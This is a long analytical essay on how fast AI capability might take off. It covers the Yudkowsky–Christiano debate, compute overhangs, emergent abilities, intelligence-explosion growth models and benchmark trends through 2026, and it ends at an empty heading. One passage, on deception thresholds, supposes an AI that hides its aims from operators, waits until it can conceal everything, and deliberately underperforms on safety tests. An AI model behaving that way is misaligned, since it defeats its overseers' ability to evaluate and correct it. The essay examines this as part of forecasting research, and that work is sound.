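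AI Impacts objects that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps, so simplicity alone is weak evidence for a jump. One might come from an algorithm whose running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier algorithms as problems get bigger. Christiano knew of no such discovery that had made old problems a hundred times easier and had a large economic effect. He said even one example would make him more sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff.

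It's hard to say beforehand where a field begins and ends, which weakens the reply that competition keeps progress gradual. In 1903 a fair number of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. Yudkowsky imagined someone investing a billion dollars in an odd corner of AI before anyone else had put in a hundred million. After a surprise like that, a defender of gradual progress could always say that few people had been working in that corner. The reply is most convincing for methods that large companies are already competing to improve.

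Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research had come to only $100 billion and then reached $1 trillion in a single year. The usual reason to expect small steps would then no longer hold.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched that of humans. Its usefulness would then take roughly a year to double, not weeks. His main example was Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming model. He guessed that its value would climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. He expected coding assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad, and to greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. He also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before then.

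Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary right up to a catastrophe, as much because of governments as because of AI. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely change when patients got it, because approval takes years. Likewise, being able to build better houses doesn't help where building them is illegal. A laboratory might therefore have an extremely powerful prototype while the economy still looked normal.

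For the years before that, Yudkowsky made few firm predictions. He said he should not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If the world still existed in 2031, he could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as victories for his view without saying in advance what it ruled out. The criticism is fair, because a theory that allows both stagnation and a sudden leap gets little credit when either happens. But Yudkowsky's confident claims were about systems beyond a threshold that nobody had yet reached, so smooth progress below it wouldn't count for much against him.

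In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked one "bit" of credibility, which roughly means that an observer should double the odds they give to the winner's view relative to the loser's. Christiano said an AI win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

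In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so he deserves the credit. But the medal is much better evidence that progress was fast than that it was abrupt. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but the bet did not test whether it would improve in small steps.

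The economic forecast is still unresolved. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one, so the takeoff has not begun by Christiano's test.

### Computing power that is already in place

An overhang is a resource that builds up before anyone has a method to use it fully. For AI, the resource is usually computing power. If the main obstacle to better AI is a missing method, hardware keeps accumulating while researchers look for the method, and whoever finds it can run it at enormous scale almost immediately. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution could never scale up brains this quickly. Once developers have a working artificial brain, they can make one a hundred times bigger by using a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster.

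Suppose researchers test a new method with a thousandth of the computing power their company uses to train its largest models, and that the computing power for those models normally doubles every six months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take five years at that rate. The company could make that increase in a single training run, and anyone following the method's abilities would then see roughly five years of progress at once.

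If the new method at full scale only just beat the company's old models, AI as a whole would barely advance. A large jump requires that the new method use computing power much better than the old one did, and that nobody scale it up in stages. The first condition makes the second somewhat less likely, because a method that looked very promising at a small scale would quickly attract money to scale it up. But a company convinced by the small-scale results might skip the intermediate stages.

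AI Impacts discusses another kind of overhang, in the number of copies. Finding a good design takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes far more than running it. Once a search succeeds, the same hardware could therefore run a vast number of copies. The group replies that most software works like this. A better music player can be copied onto millions of machines, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can make the effects of a jump much larger, but something else has to cause the jump.

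The group replies similarly to people who expect large gains from extra hardware because they think a bigger brain largely explains the human advantage. If adding hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, developers should be using huge amounts of it long before they reach human level. For a jump to happen, something would have to make hardware suddenly more valuable, so this argument also depends on a missing insight.

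Researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* says that most of the delay went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a successor to the transformer in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Having that computing power already available would at least shorten the period in which people could study weak versions of the new method.

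Caution can also create an overhang. Christiano thought a very abrupt takeoff was likely if people refused for a long time to let AI speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds.

### Smooth gains that look sudden

Some tasks require an AI to complete several steps in a row, such as finding a file, extracting figures and checking them, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a ten-step task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, and a hundred-step task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

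| Success at each step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | practically 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.60 to 0.70 hardly helps with the ten-step task, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 takes the system from failing almost nine times in ten to succeeding more than half the time. On the hundred-step task, a system at 0.95 still fails nearly every time. A customer who tests AI once a year on a long task could see no progress for several years and then suddenly find a useful product, even though success at each step had risen smoothly. Real systems don't fit the formula exactly. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than the figures in the table, and learning to do that could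 also produce a steep rise.

Researchers disputed this in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

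Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness with which models seem to gain abilities came from how the tests were scored. A test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for getting three digits out of four right. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sharp rise in scores became a smooth one. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

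This result removes much of the evidence for sudden change inside the models, but thresholds still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for three correct digits out of four, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one. Still, a better measure can often give warning. A developer worried about a dangerous ten-step task should record how often a model completes each step, because that number will be rising while the overall success rate is still close to zero. This only works if someone knows in advance which steps matter. Emergent abilities also appear suddenly with increases in model size rather than with time, so how long the warning lasts depends on how quickly companies build bigger models.

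Markets have thresholds too. In Yudkowsky's example, both versions of AlphaFold could predict protein shapes, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. He thought regulation raised these thresholds, because an invention that is 10% better can't get past the rules, while one like Bitcoin can grow huge before regulators stop it. Crossing such a threshold would be a sudden impact in the sense used earlier, with no discontinuity in the underlying ability.

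AI Impacts also considers whether uneven skills could cause a jump. A car must be good enough at every part of driving to replace a human driver, and by then it will probably be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles. Cycling might therefore become much safer all at once when self-driving cars arrive. This should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also usually combine a new technology with human labour before it can do the whole job. For example, a car that watches for bicycles while a person steers would bring much of the benefit earlier.

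The most worrying threshold Yudkowsky described concerns deception. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they might notice the other 5%. Once it was confident of hiding everything, it could act, so a small gain in ability would cause a complete change in behaviour. He accepted that weaker systems would come first and would avoid some actions their operators disliked, but he expected the operators to take this as good behaviour. Testing each step separately helps less here, because a system that wants to look harmless may deliberately do badly on the tests.

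### Whether a successor to language models would arrive abruptly

Some researchers think large language models will never reach human-level generality and that AGI will need a different basic method. LeCun thinks this method may still be a form of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to safe AI, also believes that language models are missing something essential, but he concludes that the change could be very abrupt, whereas people often take the need for a new method as a reason to worry less. His *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* argues that the missing piece is the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that a system with this algorithm could go from unimpressive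 to far beyond human ability with little further research.

If Byrnes is right, years of smooth progress in language models are weak evidence of how the next method will progress. His view combines the missing-insight argument with the hardware-overhang argument. A small group might develop the new method while most of the industry works on language models, so competition would not have pushed companies to build weaker versions first, and plenty of hardware would already be available.

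One reader of his post attributed most of the gap to the parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which have no equivalent in language models, rather than to the cortex itself. If so, AGI would probably be a language model with some extra parts. That would make a jump less likely, because companies could add the parts to their existing systems and sell the partial versions.

The dispute also concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten discussed Byrnes's claim that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into a true continual learner. One expected a general continual learner to quickly become superintelligent, because the AI systems that already far exceed humans in narrow fields learn this way. Another replied that language models do keep learning during training, when developers reward them for answers that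 a computer can check, and that this hasn't caused a sudden jump in their abilities; developers simply stop the learning before release.

A third commenter suggested that AI systems may have to learn fast enough before anyone finds them useful. An assistant that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five or ten, and nobody would want to use it. Continual learners might therefore improve steadily in the laboratory for years and become useful only near the end. Customers would see a sudden jump, even though researchers who measured how many examples the systems needed would have seen gradual progress.

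Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts it far away. He estimates when one might come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one common form, a situation that has lasted *a* years has an *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years. It therefore has a 25% chance of ending within *a* ÷ 3 years and a 50% chance of ending within *a* years. By his count, nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning began. This gives a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five.

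The rule is crude, and the answer depends on which past advances one counts. Alexander thinks it probably gives dates that are too late, because the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier scientific field. Even if his dates are right, they show only that a new paradigm could come soon, not whether it would cause a jump.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects AI progress to be continuous. He says that new paradigms have usually let scaling continue after an old method ran out, and that laboratories won't risk switching while language models still improve. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried ideas they already had, after which progress would resume where it had stopped, at about the same rate.

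This is in tension with Alexander's point that the hardware already exists. If a new method used that hardware only slightly more efficiently than language models do, progress would continue from about where it had stopped. If the method were ten or a hundred times more efficient, the first full-scale system would start well above the old trend. Alexander's forecast assumes that the replacement will be a modest improvement when laboratories first adopt it, while Byrnes assumes it will be a large one. Alexander has the better case if the successor comes from ideas that large laboratories have already tested and shelved, because the laboratories have had a chance to see those ideas' value on a small scale. If it comes from research that hardly anyone has funded, Byrnes has the better case.

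## How far AI research done by AI could speed up progress

The oldest argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI will take over improving AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote him as an example of the view that fully automating research is enough to cause an explosion. In their models it isn't enough, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or the research may have to wait for something the machines can't supply.

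The feedback loop starts when an AI company has its systems write code, analyse papers, generate training data and eventually choose and run experiments. This research produces better software, such as a new network design, a new training method or better tools around the model. The same chips can then run more copies of the AI, or more capable ones. The company then gets more research done the next month, so the next improvement comes sooner unless it is harder to find.

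Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI research done by AI may not need better chips to speed up progress, because software improvements can make AI much more capable on hardware a company already owns. They are responding to sceptics, who often object that better chips take a long time to build. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed stock of hardware. If this happens, they think the first systems that can do all of AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

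Some of the speedup from automating AI research would come before any explosion. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than it is now, even if it never accelerated again. An explosion would also require each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

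### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose AI already does all the research. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does on a given chip, and let *E* be all the research effort spent so far. Then

*S* = *E*^*r*

where *r* is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Since the number of chips is fixed, research effort per month is proportional to *S*. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research.

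Doubling *S* requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and each doubling takes as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

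| *r* | Each doubling's length, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, all the times in the table would be a twelfth as long.

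When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after less than three and a half years. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, say that frictions in finite systems usually bend this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. They say nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow for automated AI research.

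The model leaves out human researchers, experiments that need their own chips, and the time spent waiting for a new system to train. In the model, many mediocre AI researchers count as much as one excellent researcher if their total output is the same. It also holds the returns to research constant, although some kinds of improvement must run out. *S* measures efficiency rather than what AI can do.

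Most of these omissions make acceleration look easier than it is, but the model also leaves out money. Cunningham and colleagues consider a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could cause acceleration even if better software alone didn't.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In the model, ideas get harder to find whatever the value of *r*. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before. Diminishing returns to AI research therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the supply of automated research.

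The difficulty of finding new ideas seems to grow faster in the wider economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, reports that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged. Economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this work as showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate.

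Economists disagree about why research productivity has fallen, and some of the possible causes would not apply to AI. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, says the White House science office appears to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries simply get harder as knowledge accumulates. Ekerdt, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attributes much of the decline to less able people becoming researchers as the sector expanded, which lowered the average researcher's ability by between 37% and 53%. Correcting for this reduces the measured fall in research productivity by the same proportion. A company that runs more copies of an AI model doesn't have this problem, because every copy is equally able. The economy-wide figures may therefore understate how much automated research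 could achieve.

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* for AI software by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while research effort doubled, *r* would be ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. They concluded that software has probably improved fast enough for an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range for *r* as 1 to 4 and lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The ranges around the chess and vision estimates all extend below 1.

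All these estimates come from years in which companies were also buying far more chips. If researchers found better methods partly because they could run more experiments, the added hardware caused some of the progress, and *r* would be lower if hardware were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. This seems to be a serious weakness in using past values of *r* to predict a software explosion, and better estimates from the same period wouldn't remove it.

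### Why both automation and efficiency matter

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects to treating all research effort as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

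An explosion in his model requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise total research to only about six times what the human staff could do alone, on his baseline assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. If AI can do nine-tenths, the limit is several hundred times.

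If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the company has the same amount of AI labour to spread across them.

Tadepalli combines several measures to estimate that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of research staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

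Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this finding with the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing 50% of the work before, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but its range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below the threshold.

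Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too old to support a precise probability.

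The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for the five other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ more than tenfold. One study, based on the falling price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a science test, finds that the computing power needed falls to less than a third each year, after allowing for better hardware. Another identifies a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, but finds that only a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, is independent of the scale of training. If most gains appear only when companies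 train at ever larger scale, they might stop once the amount of hardware stops growing.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. He calls it a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a complete account of computing power's role in one. Some forecasts of very rapid takeoff give prominence to the possibility that AI develops far better judgement than the best human researchers about which ideas to pursue. His model includes this only as a gain in efficiency.

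### How much better AI adds to research now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop without modelling individual tasks. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if people, chips and data stopped increasing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It would if the product of three effects is above 1: how much extra research improves software efficiency, how much better software raises capability, and how much more capable AI adds to research.

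They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which puts the returns to research at 1. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to at least triple research productivity, which works out to a gain of about 15% per point.

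A rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, is that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would not quite double it. Progress slows down even with returns to research of exactly 1, because tripling the software's efficiency doesn't triple the amount of research, contrary to the simple model's assumption.

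This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula instead of tripling lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold.

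The estimate of 9% is uncertain too. Technical workers in one METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the AI company Anthropic put the figure at around four times for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues find such reports hard to interpret, but think the upward trend is clear. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

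### Experiments and training time

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used the other tenth. If a company had a million AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. One study used past changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to investigate this, but its results were inconclusive.

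Training is another bottleneck, because each new generation of AI may take months to train. Eth and Davidson accept that both bottlenecks will slow progress, but they think workarounds are plausible. Better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies could keep shortening them. This is reasonable, but a company can't get the full benefit of both faster training and better models. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the company can train a model of the old quality in a tenth of the time, or a much better one in the same time as before. The same gain also can't help both to run more AI researchers and to train their successors, unless it makes both running and training more efficient.

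A company may also automate some parts of its research long before others. Suppose a process takes 100 hours of computing, divided equally between two stages, and AI makes one stage ten times as efficient. The process then takes 55 hours. Making that stage a hundred times as efficient only reduces the total to 50.5 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI also begins to improve the slower stage. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

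Some spurts of progress seem likely, because AI is better at problems whose solutions a computer can check. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that agents will do well at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers track many measures and make many ideas work together. Most of the difficulty in refining a finished model is in gaining the last one to three per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. The article compares present hopes with the enthusiasm, from around 2017 to 2022, for software that would automatically search for better network designs.

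Genewein and colleagues discuss frictions that would apply even to companies with a growing supply of hardware. More advanced models may need much more computing power to run, which would use up some of the efficiency gains. High-quality data may run out, though models might generate replacements by acting in simulations or in the world. Each equal step in ability may also require multiplying effective computing power (the amount of hardware times the efficiency of the software), in which case even exponential growth in effective computing power would bring only steady progress.

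In a research note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham reviewed a similar list of possible bottlenecks. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right, since nobody has yet run an AI company on AI researchers alone and few of the relevant quantities are public. But it is a weak conclusion, because it doesn't estimate how likely such an acceleration is.

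### Physical experiments

Outside computing, experiments often take a fixed amount of time. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever the researchers are. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to test how far this limits the advantage of a very intelligent AI. Agents in the simulation search for discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent.

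With probability *b*, an agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect chooser (*b* = 1) succeeds every time and an ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1) succeeds 19% of the time, so the perfect chooser is about five times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage approaches a factor of ten but never exceeds it.

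In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times as fast. Making agents wait for authorisation at some points reduced the advantage of intelligence further. In the digital setting, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without these delays, but only 2.8 times as fast with them.

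The tenfold limit comes from assuming that the ordinary agent picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. If it did so one time in a thousand, the limit would be a thousandfold. The simulation also leaves out ways a clever agent could speed up the testing itself, such as running tests in parallel or finding a quicker experiment that answers the same question. But whatever the numbers, if a discovery requires a series of slow experiments, each depending on the last, better thinking can remove the wasted ones but can't shorten those that remain.

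Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception, and much of AI research is digital. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect limits on how quickly AI could transform medicine or materials than on how quickly it could improve its own software. The argument still applies to chip manufacturing, which is one reason the case for an explosion focuses on software.

### Weak and strong recursion

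People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping a programmer to AI running a laboratory by itself. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, separates two cases in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for building more railways, and AI has been an input into better AI for years.

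Strong recursion means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for something close to this, and its *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached recursive self-improvement and that it isn't inevitable.

Ball wrote shortly after METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He argued that this looked more like weak recursion if human researchers set the tasks, following objectives that human managers chose. He saw ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI but almost none of strong recursion. He wanted laws and norms to keep people in control of AI development, but opposed a ban on using AI to help develop better AI.

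The distinction helps determine who is in charge, but it doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can occur even though people always do some of the research, so weak recursion could be enough to cause one. Progress could also slow under full automation if the returns to research were too low. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen. The fact that humans still manage the research is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about the speed of AI progress.

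### How sudden an explosion would be

The growth curves in these models are smooth, so they contain no discontinuities of the kind AI Impacts looked for, but they can climb very fast. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the fifth to tenth doublings take nine months altogether. A company that released nothing during those nine months could then surprise the public with six years' progress at the original rate, though its own staff would have watched it happen.

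Passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration may speed up progress only slightly. In the simple model, with *r* at 1.07 and a first doubling of a year, ten doublings take about eight years, compared with ten years for steady exponential growth. The two would be hard to tell apart for the first few years. Calling both this case and the case with *r* at 2 an explosion obscures the difference in speed, which is most of what matters for planning a response.

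An explosion through software alone would also start from a slower pace of progress than today's. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending on chips (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Algorithms therefore account for a little under half of the growth, measured in doublings. If companies stopped adding hardware, software progress would have to more than double in speed to keep effective computing power growing at the same rate. Companies will probably keep buying chips, though, so faster software progress would add to the existing growth.

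A sudden jump could come from removing a bottleneck. Suppose AI has made most stages of an AI company's research extremely efficient, but the company still waits for people to choose the experiments. If a new model can suddenly choose them well, the company gets the benefit of all the earlier improvements at once. Those improvements would have been an overhang of research ability, similar to the overhang of computing power that a missing insight might release. In the growth models, removing a bottleneck could have a large effect, but the timing depends on when AI learns the missing skill, which can't be predicted from the equations.

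An acceleration in AI research might also take a while to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that computers can check, but slowly at tasks for which good data are scarce. Laboratories would then see explosive progress in AI well before most employers did.

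Even broad capabilities take time to affect the economy. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says AI will probably be as big as the Industrial Revolution, but doubts the growth rates many people in Silicon Valley predict. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the years new medicines spend in trials and awaiting approval. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds delays from court cases, old computer systems and political opposition, and says people confuse a model improving itself with an entire economy doing so.

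These delays make sudden economic change less likely, but they do much less to slow research inside an AI company. Dangers that depend on hospitals, factories or armies adopting AI would probably develop over years, but dangers from a system its developer has not yet released could develop as fast as the research does.

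## What measurements of AI capability show up to late 2026

Growth models can't settle whether AI progress is speeding up, because nobody knows the right values to put into them. AI systems' measured scores are more direct evidence. The main public measures show an acceleration (a steeper trend) around 2024 and a fairly steady climb since then. Data from inside Anthropic suggest a second acceleration, starting around October 2025. No broad measure shows a jump of the size AI Impacts looked for.

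### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves on later data, which reduces the risk of finding an acceleration only because someone chose where the line bends after seeing the data. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. The simplest curve was a straight line, two others allowed a break in the line, and the remaining five, which included a hyperbola, could bend upwards.

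For the ECI, the researchers fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores of the following six months. They then added the next model and repeated both steps, continuing until they ran out of data. A curve that bends sharply to match past scores will do badly on this test if the bend was a coincidence.

The single line was not the best predictor on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They started above the older trend and have improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the study can't distinguish a single change of pace from progress that keeps accelerating.

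WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

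### A steady climb on the index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before. There is little sign of further acceleration since. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The difference between 14 and 16 is small enough that it could come from the choice of first and last model.

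A jump of ten years' progress at the old rate would have required one model to gain about 80 points. Scores rose about 41 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra. At this pace, a model that gained 15 points at once would skip a year of progress. A 15-point gain is nearly the distance from GPT-5 to Astra, but AI Impacts would not count it as a jump.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

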